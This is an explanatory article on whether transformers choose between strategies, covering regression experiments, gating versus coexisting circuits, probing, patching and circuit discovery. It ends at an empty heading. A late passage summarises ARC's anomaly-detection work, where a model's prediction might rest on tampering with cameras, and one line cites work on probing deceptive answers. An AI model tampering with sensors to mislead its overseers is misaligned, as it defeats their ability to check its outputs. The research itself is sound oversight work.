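# Can neural networks learn to choose between computational strategies?

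## What does it mean for a neural network to choose between strategies?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a body of data, and afterwards the weights usually stay fixed. Many problems given to neural networks can be solved in several ways, and the best method often depends on the details of the problem. Computer scientists have studied how to choose between methods in ordinary software since the 1970s, under the name "algorithm selection". A related question in neural network research is whether a single network with fixed weights can carry out several methods and use the one that suits each input.

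### Sparse rules and dense rules

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studies networks trained on a problem small enough to reason about exactly. A hidden rule multiplies each of twenty input numbers by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The network receives sixteen examples of inputs with their correct outputs, then predicts the output for a new set of inputs. The rule is sparse in half of the training problems, with only two nonzero coefficients, and dense in the other half, with all twenty nonzero. Sparse and dense are examples of regimes, which are hidden properties of the data that determine which method works best.

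Sixteen examples supply sixteen equations, but the rule has twenty unknowns. In the dense case infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly, and a method needs some further principle for picking one. Ridge regression and the lasso, two standard statistical methods, both add a penalty for large coefficients. They minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared coefficients and the lasso the sum of their absolute sizes. Cutting a coefficient from 0.01 to zero saves only 0.0001 under the ridge penalty, so there is almost no pull towards an exact zero, whereas the lasso penalty falls by the full 0.01. Spreading an effect over several inputs pays under ridge and not under the lasso: one coefficient of 1 costs 1 under either penalty, but two coefficients of 0.5 cost 0.5 under ridge and still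 1 under the lasso. Tibshirani, who introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, drew the same contrast: ridge shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, while the lasso shrinks some and sets others to zero.

This makes the lasso a good match for the sparse case, where it will usually find the two coefficients that matter and predict the output exactly. Ridge spreads their effect over all twenty coefficients. With random inputs and no noise, sixteen examples determine the rule in sixteen of its twenty dimensions. Ridge leaves the variation from the other four unexplained, which is on average a fifth of the variation in the output.

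No method can do better than that in the dense case. Gelman (2013) quotes Tibshirani as saying that if the truth is dense, no method will recover it without a large amount of data per parameter. Ridge suits dense rules only in the sense that no other method has a lower average error when the coefficients come from a bell curve. The lasso does worse because, with sixteen examples, it sets at least four nonzero coefficients to zero.

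Nobody tells the network which regime it faces, but the examples are enough to determine it. For any pair of inputs, two coefficients can be chosen to fit two examples, since two equations fix two unknowns. If the rule is dense, the probability that those coefficients also fit a third example is zero. A statistician could therefore test each of the 190 pairs of the twenty inputs against all sixteen examples and call the rule sparse if one pair fits. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that a network trained on the even mixture predicted about as well in each regime as networks trained on that regime alone, but it is difficult to say what such a network is doing.

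### Rice's formulation

In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) gave the general problem its standard form. It consists of a space of problems, a set of measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, a measure of performance, and a mapping from features to algorithms. The task is to find a mapping S such that, for each problem x with features f(x), the algorithm S(f(x)) performs as well as possible on x. In the regression case, a problem is a set of sixteen examples, a useful feature is how well the best pair of coefficients fits them, the algorithms are ridge and the lasso, and performance is prediction error. The mapping selects the lasso when the fit is perfect and ridge otherwise.

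A good mapping from problems to strategies can bring large gains. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, the best of 35 programs solved 77% of 300 instances. Picking the best program for each instance would have raised that to 92%.

Rice's scheme describes systems in which an engineer has specified the algorithms and built the mapping. Nobody designs these in a trained network, so if it contains them, researchers have to find them in the weights, and they need terms to describe what they are looking for.

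### Inside a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or, in the regression case, the numbers in the examples). It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Yadlowsky and colleagues used networks with 12 layers, vectors of 256 numbers and 9.5 million weights.

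Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work side by side, eight per layer in this case. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, write the attention step for the vector hᵢ at position i as

new hᵢ = hᵢ + (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ σ(⟨Qₘhᵢ, Kₘhⱼ⟩) · Vₘhⱼ,

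where m runs over the heads, j over the N positions, and the matrices Q, K and V are fixed weights. The function σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, stands in for the softmax function that most transformers use. Each head scores how well position j matches what position i needs, then copies over information from j in proportion to the score. The matrices never change after training, but the scores depend on the input, so the same weights can route information differently for different prompts.

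Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers use what earlier layers added to it, so it could contain a variable that determines which strategy the network chooses.

A transformer performs in-context learning when it works out a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The regression problem is a pure instance because every prompt has a new rule. With in-weights learning, by contrast, the network answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

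A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces some behaviour. They measure its faithfulness by disabling everything else and checking how much of the behaviour remains. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as sparse or dense, from the network's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use activation patching, in which they record an internal state while the network processes one prompt, insert it into a run on another prompt, and check how the answer changes. If inserting a state from a dense prompt into a run on a sparse one changes a lasso-like answer to a ridge-like one, that state helps cause the difference.

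### Five explanations for one performance

Suppose that a network predicts well on sparse and dense rules alike. At least five kinds of internal organisation could produce that result.

A network might use one fixed strategy that is good enough for both regimes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, prove a simple lower bound on how much this loses. If the best method in each regime beats every other by at least a margin γ, then a network that always applies the same method loses, on average, at least γ times the share of problems for which that method is not the best. A network that always ran ridge would leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained on every sparse problem, where the lasso leaves almost nothing. An experimenter would notice a margin that large but might miss a small one, and the margin may be small in many real tasks.

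The network might instead run one procedure with an adjustable parameter. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on regression problems with two levels of noise. Ridge regression is the best predictor at both levels, but the higher noise requires a stronger penalty. A network could handle both by estimating the noise and setting the penalty λ to match. Psychologists similarly disagree about whether people choose from a "toolbox" of separate strategies or adjust a single one, an "adjustable spanner", and have found it hard to tell which from people's choices alone.

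Under the hypothesis of coexisting circuits, the network contains a sparse-rule circuit and a dense-rule circuit, each with its own trigger, and no mechanism that decides between them. When an input triggers only one circuit, you can't tell from the output alone whether the network has such a mechanism. An input that triggers both can reveal the difference, because without one, both circuits respond.

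A blend is a weighted average of several strategies' answers. Constant weights do badly when different regimes favor different strategies. Zhang and Ma consider two equally common regimes and two methods, each unbiased in its own regime and off by Δ in the other. An average that gives one method weight λ (here a mixing weight, no longer a penalty) has a bias of (1 − λ)Δ in that method's regime and λΔ in the other. The mean squared bias is ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²]Δ², which is at least Δ²/4. This bound doesn't apply when the weights depend on the input, which makes such a blend a much more serious candidate.

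We should also expect a blend in principle, because the Bayes predictor, which has the lowest expected error over the distribution of problems, is itself a blend when the regime is uncertain. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, work out a case in which a hidden rule pairs each of sixteen symbols with another. The rule is equally likely to be a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount, or an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. One example fits both kinds of rule equally well. If a second example shows the same shift, the probability of a rotation rises to 93.8%, because a rotation guarantees that match and an arbitrary pairing produces it with probability 1/15. A third matching example raises it to 99.5%. After two matching examples, the ideal prediction puts about 94.2% on the symbol that the rotation implies and divides the rest equally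 among the other unused symbols. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a transformer, trained on two families of regression problems, whose implied coefficients followed such a Bayesian mixture.

The last candidate is a selector, an internal variable that is computed from the input, shared by several strategies, and controls which of them determines the answer. Zhang and Ma define this structure as a chain in which the input produces an internal representation, the representation produces a route variable, and the answer depends on that variable through a computation specific to one family of methods. "Choosing" in this sense requires only that such a variable exists and has this effect, not that the network deliberates.

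A blend and a selector can be almost impossible to tell apart by their answers. As evidence accumulates, the ideal blend puts nearly all its weight on one strategy and behaves like a selector. In the noiseless regression case, sixteen examples are far more than enough to identify the regime, so an ideal blend and an ideal selector would make the same predictions. They could differ only with one or two examples, or on kinds of rules absent from training. Zhang and Ma state that accuracy alone does not establish routing, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still lists how a transformer selects the correct rule in context as an open question. Distinguishing a blend from a selector requires testing unusual inputs and intervening inside the network.

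### When are two strategies really two?

All of this assumes that strategies can be counted, but the count depends on how the procedures are described. "Test for sparsity, then run the lasso or ridge" is one program and computes one function. The lecture notes *HDS6 penalized regression* put different penalties into a single formula with an index that selects the penalty, so the lasso and ridge become two settings of one procedure. The teaching slides *Linear Regression 1* (2023) instead call ridge regression alone a family of procedures, one for each value of λ. Bai and colleagues count the same way, describing a transformer that switches between two ridge penalties as selecting between algorithms.

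Comparing inputs and outputs is not enough to tell whether two strategies are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) describes two programs that find the cheapest network of links connecting a set of points, one by an efficient method and the other by exhaustive search. They compute the same function, but nobody would call them the same algorithm. An older paper with the same title (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition can capture when two algorithms are the same. It points out that Euclid found greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction, while textbooks use division and still call the method Euclid's. Whether the two count as one algorithm depends on the purpose. The difference matters to someone running the program on a simple processor, but may not matter to a mathematician using the idea in a proof.

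Their most relevant example is a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions, of which any one run needs only six. One program asks a question, follows the branch, and asks the next. Another reads all 63 answers at once and looks up the result in a gigantic table. These seem to be different algorithms, but there are also programs between them that read the first k answers at once and then proceed step by step. As k goes from 1 to 63, the first program turns into the second, and the algorithm doesn't clearly change at any step. The elastic net, which *Ridge Regularization* (2020) presents alongside ridge and the lasso, similarly connects those two methods by combining their penalties.

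Transformers can likewise be described in more than one way. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) distinguishes two theoretical views of in-context learning and draws on both. In one, a transformer approximates a Bayes predictor, and in the other, it runs an algorithm on the examples. Both descriptions could fit the same network, which would perform a single Bayesian calculation at one level of description and choose between two methods at another.

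The question is still meaningful, but an answer needs a stated criterion. For someone who wants to predict what a network will do on new inputs, or after a change to its internal states, it is natural to define a strategy as a procedure for getting from input to answer, identified by how its answers vary across inputs and interventions and not by accuracy alone. In a sparse problem, changing one of the eighteen inputs that do not matter in the new case moves ridge's prediction but not the lasso's, because the lasso gives that input a coefficient of zero. By this criterion they are two strategies, even if one formula covers both. Ridge with two nearby penalties is closer to one strategy with an adjustable setting, though where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention.

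### Selection in training, selection at run time, and cost

The sentence "the network chose the lasso" can describe two different events. In selection during training, the data and the learning process determine which strategies the weights come to hold. When Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network only on sparse rules, it predicted poorly on dense ones, which suggests that it had learned no suitable method for them. In selection at run time, the weights are fixed, and the network uses one of the strategies it holds for one prompt and another for the next. A network can show the first kind of selection without the second if training produces only one of several possible strategies, which the network then applies to every prompt.

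A more demanding form of run-time selection also takes into account the resources each computation uses. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives and has time for only some of the simulations that would inform her. Metareasoning is the problem of deciding which computations to run by weighing their expected benefit against the resources they use. In the paper's formulation, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision, assuming later computations are also chosen well, minus a penalty for the resources used by the whole sequence. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act. An ordinary transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic in one pass over a prompt whichever strategy it uses, so the regression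 network saves nothing by picking the method that needs less computation. The amount of computation starts to matter once a model can decide how many steps to take before it answers.

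## How can a selector be told apart from circuits that merely coexist?

A toy example shows which unfamiliar inputs and which interventions can separate a selector from coexisting circuits.

### Two networks that agree on every training input

Suppose that strategies A and B each produce a number, and that every training input contains exactly one of two cues. The cue s accompanies problems that suit A, and the cue d accompanies problems that suit B. Each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. A gated network computes a single variable g from the cues and uses it to divide the output between the strategies:

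y = gA + (1 − g)B, where g = (1 + s − d)/2.

A two-trigger network has a separate trigger for each strategy:

y = aA + bB, where a = s and b = d.

The variable g is a selector, while the triggers a and b belong to coexisting circuits. If only cue s is present, then g = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, and both networks output A. If only cue d is present, both output B. The triggers sum to one on every training input only because each training input contained exactly one cue.

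The table gives the outputs for a problem on which A produces 10 and B produces 4.

| Condition | Gated network | Two-trigger network |
|---|---|---|
| Only cue s | 10 | 10 |
| Only cue d | 4 | 4 |
| Both cues | 7 | 14 |
| Neither cue | 7 | 0 |
| Only cue s, with g or a halved | 7 | 5 |
| Only cue s, with g or a copied from a run with only cue d | 4 | 0 |
| Only cue s, with A's output set to zero | 0 | 0 |

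The two networks differ most when the cues conflict. As long as g lies between 0 and 1, the gated network's output lies between 4 and 10, so an output of 14 rules it out. An output of 7 is weaker evidence for a gate, because g = 0.5 would produce it, but so would a two-trigger network in which a later step divided the total by a + b. Transformers contain similar steps. Softmax makes each attention head's weights sum to one, and layer normalisation rescales the whole residual stream. A shared denominator makes each strategy's influence depend on the other's trigger, so whether it counts as a selector is partly a matter of definition.

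A gate can also resolve a conflict completely. If g equaled s, the gated network would output 10 with both cues and 4 with neither, making B its default strategy.

Inputs with conflicting or absent cues can be hard to build. For the regression network, one could draw eight of the sixteen examples from a sparse rule and eight from a dense one. But nothing in training resembled such a prompt, so an odd answer might only be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

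Changing one trigger avoids this problem because the input stays ordinary. Halving g removes half of A's contribution and adds half of B's, so the output falls from 10 to 7. Halving a also removes half of A's contribution but adds nothing from B, so the output falls to 5.

Patching the supposed gate is a stronger version of the same test. The donor run should use a problem with different answers, such as A = 20 and B = 6. If the patch transfers only the choice of strategy, the gated network applies B to the original problem and outputs 4. An output of 6 would mean that the patch had carried over the donor's answer. In the two-trigger network, copying a alone turns A off without turning B on, which gives 0, and copying b alone gives 14. But copying both triggers gives 4, as in the gated network. Patching a whole layer may well copy both at once, in which case the test can't distinguish the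 two networks.

### Why a takeover proves little

The gated network doesn't switch to B when A stops working, because g depends on the cues and not on whether A produces anything useful. With A disabled, both networks output 0. B would take over only if the gate also responded to A's output, as it would in a backup system.

Language models often show what looks like a takeover. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random components during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

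Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, which is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. They attribute possibly 30% of it to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the final scores. Removing a head's output tends to make the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, and other components appear to compensate even if none has changed its output.

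*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a second explanation that doesn't require a selector. Suppose A writes 13 into the residual stream and another component always subtracts 3/13 of whatever A writes, leaving 10. Disabling A also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 10 instead of 13. The other component is following the same rule as before, even though it appears to have added 3 to compensate. The paper calls such a component a counterweight.

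To distinguish a counterweight from a backup, they weaken the signal in steps. A backup should stay at its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. They write a component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it takes its value from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. A counterweight has a negative slope γ. In four language models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied those neurons' signal and measured 81 downstream components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines that they fitted at three doses predicted the response at two further doses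 with a median error of 9% of the response range.

This is decent evidence against backups that switch on abruptly, at least on this task and for components the authors had picked because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. A straight line is also consistent with a soft gate, since B's contribution in the gated network, (1 − g)B, rises steadily as g falls. It matters whether the experimenter turns down A's output or its gate. In the toy networks B doesn't respond to A's output at all, so a response in a real network would show a path from one component to the other, but that path might be a counterweight rather than a selector.

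### Finding the right variable

Changing a trigger or patching a gate requires knowing where it is. Probing, the obvious way to find it, fails in the toy pair because on ordinary inputs a probe could decode the strategy in use with perfect accuracy from g, from either trigger or from the cues themselves.

In a real network, a probe may also pick up unused information left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this error and its opposite in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. A search guided by probes could therefore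 select a variable the network doesn't use and miss the one that affects its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthful and deceptive answers to factual questions, where many of the features a probe relied on had little causal role in the model's behaviour.

Interventions are better evidence, but many explanations may still fit their results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each of these had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons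 that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings, including at least one for each algorithm, for which every interchange intervention had the effect that the algorithm predicted.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions reduced the number, up to about four functions. That might be mildly encouraging for networks with several strategies, but these networks computed all their functions at once and did not select among them.

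XOR has only four distinct inputs, which leaves room for many different explanations of the network, and Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They think preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a rival may need only one more neuron. One option they discuss is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it, even if it isn't unique.

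That option helps with selectors only if the predictions cover the right interventions. Suppose an experimenter studying the two-trigger network takes every donor state from an ordinary input and always swaps a and b together. The triggers then sum to one in every run, so the hypothesis of a single gate passes every test. It would fail if the experimenter changed only one trigger. The strength of a claim to have found a selector therefore depends on how thoroughly the experimenter has tried to break the link between the strategies' weights.

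### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

The tests also assume that the experimenter has found the strategies. This is difficult because the usual way of finding circuits returns one circuit per dataset. Researchers collect examples of a task, score how much each connection in the model contributes to the answer on each example, average the scores across examples, and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that averaging treats all examples as instances of the same computation, and tests what happens when they aren't.

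They built a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding, a task in which the prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C and then ask what box D contains. They measured faithfulness as

(circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where each term is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and for a wrong alternative. The baseline is the model with all circuit components disabled. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model, 0 if it does no better than the baseline, and less than 0 if it does worse. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, with circuits made of the top 5% of connections:

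| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the two separate circuits can perform the other's task, yet the circuit from the mixture performs each task at least as well as the separate circuit for that task. This seems to be because it is mostly a union of the two. Of its connections, 15% appear only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a network uses a single mechanism. The shared 28% might include a selector, or it might consist of components that any task needs, and the faithfulness score can't distinguish these possibilities.

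Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether each circuit remained faithful on the other variant. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The drop can be large, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

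The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way pairs are much harder to interpret. One mechanism may contain the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. The circuits in one-way pairs shared about as many connections as those that transferred both ways (a median overlap of 0.55 against 0.54), compared with 0.45 for the pairs that failed entirely. In the list-retrieval task, overlap and transfer both declined gradually as the positions moved further apart, which looks more like one procedure that changes by degrees than like a set of separate strategies. (Other researchers have found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding.)

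Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they list the connections that together account for 99% of the total contribution. They compress these lists, which cover up to about a million connections, into 20 numbers per example, and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm. They then use the usual method to find one circuit per group. As a control, they also divide the examples at random.

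The grouping works well when the differences are large. In GPT-2 Small, it divided a mixture of two tasks into seven groups, none of which contained examples of both. Circuits for one task scored near zero on almost all examples of the other, whereas circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both. The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. But only four of those pairs showed a clear division of labour between the resulting circuits, and a fifth showed a weak one, while random groups produced a boundary in two. On the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than chance.

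For these reasons Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. The contribution scores are estimates, and the groups depend on choices such as how many to look for. Someone still has to test whether a group's circuit does what its label suggests. Even better clustering would not show what decided which strategy each example used. Both toy networks would produce two perfect groups, one for A and one for B, because the groups record only the strategy used.

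### Several copies that vote

Networks can also run several procedures in parallel and combine their outputs in a way that resembles choosing. The clearest example comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, who trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where counting returns to zero after 58 much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. The networks placed each number on a circle. Some of them then used what the authors call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points and determines which slice of the disc it falls in. For numbers u and v, the score of a candidate answer c is

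Clock: cos(w(u + v − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(u − v)/2)| × cos(w(u + v − c)),

where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k determines how the numbers are arranged around the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, so Zhong and colleagues needed something other than accuracy to separate the algorithms. They used the extra factor in the Pizza formula, which makes the network's confidence depend on the difference between u and v. On their measure of how little that difference matters, which runs from 0 to 1, a typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85.

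The extra factor is also a weakness. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. With only one circle, the Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time. With three circles (k = 17, 3 and 44), it was right 91.4% of the time, because each circle puts different pairs of numbers on opposite sides.

The formula shows how the copies compensate for one another. If u and v differ by 10, the extra factor is about 0.93 for the first circle, 0.03 for the second and 0.13 for the third, so the first copy largely determines the answer. If they differ by 26, the factors are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, and the first copy contributes little. Each copy's contribution shrinks where that copy is unreliable, and the network adds up the contributions, but no variable compares the copies. They are therefore coexisting circuits, although they achieve much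 of what a selector would achieve by picking the reliable copy for each pair of numbers.

Clock and Pizza can count as one strategy or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. In this account, groups of neurons each narrow down the answer, and the network combines their results. The distinction still matters for predicting how confident a network will be about a particular pair of numbers.

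### Different explanations for different inputs

If a network computes differently on different inputs, its explanation can also vary by input. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that a given layer has already computed X + Y and still holds Z separately. To test it, they found the part of the layer's state that best matched X + Y, replaced it with the corresponding part from a run on other numbers, and checked whether the answer changed as the hypothesis predicted. In the middle layers, every informative hypothesis of this kind was right for some pairs of inputs and wrong for others.

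Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine causal models by dividing the inputs into sets and assigning a different model to each. In their illustration, a network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. A trivial model, in which the network simply computes the full sum, is always available and perfectly accurate, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches that sum. The researchers measure the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs it assigns to models more informative than the trivial one, and they look for the strongest combination at a given level of accuracy.

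On a second task, with 64 possible logical expressions as inputs, single models covered at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required accuracy to 80%, both single and combined models covered all the inputs.

Some of this gain is automatic. The search first takes the largest set of inputs that any one model can explain and then looks for further sets among the rest, so a combination can't cover less than its best member. A more serious limitation for finding selectors is that the search assigns inputs according to which model fits, so the resulting sets need not correspond to any property that the network computes. In the formal definition, the input directly determines whether each intermediate variable is active, with no shared variable in between, which makes a combined model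 more like the two-trigger network than the gated one. To turn a combined model into evidence for a selector, someone would have to find an internal state that tracks the division between the sets, patch it, and show that an input from one set now follows the other set's model.

### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

All these methods assume that a difference between mechanisms leaves a trace that a researcher can find with reasonable effort. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), questioned that assumption in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). He was concerned with AI systems that predict sensor readings. In the example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts that cameras will show a diamond in a vault. It may predict this because the diamond will be there or because someone will tamper with the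 cameras, and researchers would like to know which.

Christiano's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random number r smaller than n and checking whether rⁿ leaves remainder r after division by n. Primes always pass, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each prime factor minus one) all happen to divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, and we can't tell from the test result which reason applies.

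Better tests exist. If n is an odd prime, then among the positive numbers below n, only 1 and n − 1 leave remainder 1 when squared and divided by n. The Rabin–Miller test looks for other numbers with this property, and for 561 it can find 67, since 67² = 4489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Christiano wrote that in every case he knew of where two clearly distinct mechanisms lead to the same output, there is a known efficient method for telling them apart. He found this only somewhat reassuring, because it is hard to look for counterexamples without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering with sensors.

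Readers replied that the question has two versions, which are whether an efficient method of telling the mechanisms apart exists and whether a general procedure can take a network and produce such a method. An efficient method exists for the Fermat test, but nobody knows how to get from the Fermat test to a better test automatically. Christiano agreed that requiring a general procedure, taken literally, is too much to ask, since someone could deliberately scramble a network's internal workings. He proposed the weaker requirement that finding the method be no harder than training the network was.

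Another reader objected that the example shows a lack of ability rather than a problem of interpretation. A system that has never encountered a Carmichael number has had no chance to learn how it differs from a prime, and better training data would fix that. Christiano answered that the system could still do harm, because if it searches for anything that passes the test, it may find a Carmichael number without representing the fact that the number isn't prime.

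The objection seems right about the Fermat test, which performs the same steps on 561 as on a prime. It is therefore one strategy when judged by how answers vary across inputs and interventions. The two "mechanisms" differ in the arithmetic facts that make the test succeed, and inspecting the program's internal states need not reveal those facts. A network with a selector is a much easier case. Once researchers have located the variable that decides between A and B, they can tell which strategy produced the answer by reading its value. With coexisting circuits, they have to read each trigger separately, and they may not know how many triggers there are.

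## Do networks trained on mixed problems behave as if they choose?

A network's answers can show whether it adapts to the problem, even if they don't show how. Researchers usually train one network on a mixture of regimes and compare it with specialists, networks trained on a single regime. If the mixed network matches each specialist in its own regime, it must adapt somehow. Problems that belong to neither regime reveal more, because choosing one specialist's strategy, blending strategies and using a new one would give different answers there.

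### One network for two noise levels

Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed weights can select between regression methods according to the examples in its prompt. They also trained a network on linear rules with twenty coefficients. The outputs contained noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, and the prompt did not include the noise level. For coefficients drawn as in this experiment, the best ridge penalty λ is the number of coefficients times the noise variance, or 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 at the lower noise level and 20 × 0.25 = 5 at the higher one. The best penalty for one level is therefore too large or too small by a factor of 25 at the other.

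After twenty examples, Bai and colleagues' mixed network came close to the lowest achievable error at both noise levels, which ridge regression with a single fixed penalty can't do. Networks trained at one noise level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other. The mixed network also performed about as well as ridge regression with the better of the two penalties at every prompt length up to forty examples.

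This rules out a fixed penalty, but not a single ridge procedure with an adjustable penalty. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Half of the prompts had numerical outputs, and the other half gave only the sign of the output, as 1 or −1. With forty examples, one network matched least squares on the first type of prompt and logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, on the second. These are more clearly different methods, but the type of prompt is also much easier to recognise, because any output other than 1 or −1 shows that the prompt is of the first type.

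### Between sparse and dense

Yadlowsky and colleagues' network, trained on both sparse and dense rules, also nearly matched the specialists at other prompt lengths and when the mixture was uneven. Size mattered more for sparse rules. A network with 1.2 million weights did about as well as the full network of 9.5 million on dense rules, but clearly worse on sparse ones.

The most informative test used rules with an intermediate number of nonzero coefficients, after the network had trained only on rules with two or twenty. Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the number across the whole range and measured the mean squared difference between the mixed network's predictions and each specialist's, as a fraction of the difference between the two specialists. On very sparse and very dense rules, the mixed network's predictions nearly matched those of the corresponding specialist. At around four nonzero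 coefficients, they differed from both specialists' predictions, and the authors concluded that the network was predicting something in between. Its error was still as low as the specialists'.

If the network had consistently chosen one specialist's strategy, one of the two differences would have been close to zero. A network that switched strategies from prompt to prompt would also differ from both specialists on average, but by more than one that blended their answers. If it gave the sparse specialist's answer on half of the prompts and the dense specialist's on the rest, both differences would be about 0.5. If it averaged the two answers on every prompt, both would be 0.25, because half the distance becomes a quarter when squared. In general, the two differences add up to about 1 under switching and to less than 1 under blending.

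*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* notes that the Bayes predictor, which blends when the regime is uncertain, minimises the training loss. But it would not blend here. No pair of inputs can exactly fit sixteen noiseless examples from a rule with four nonzero coefficients, so the predictor would rule out the sparse regime. If the network blends, it presumably treats a near fit as partial evidence of sparsity. It may instead run one procedure with an adjustable bias towards small or zero coefficients, which would produce intermediate predictions without combining two answers.

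### When a simple and a complex explanation both fit

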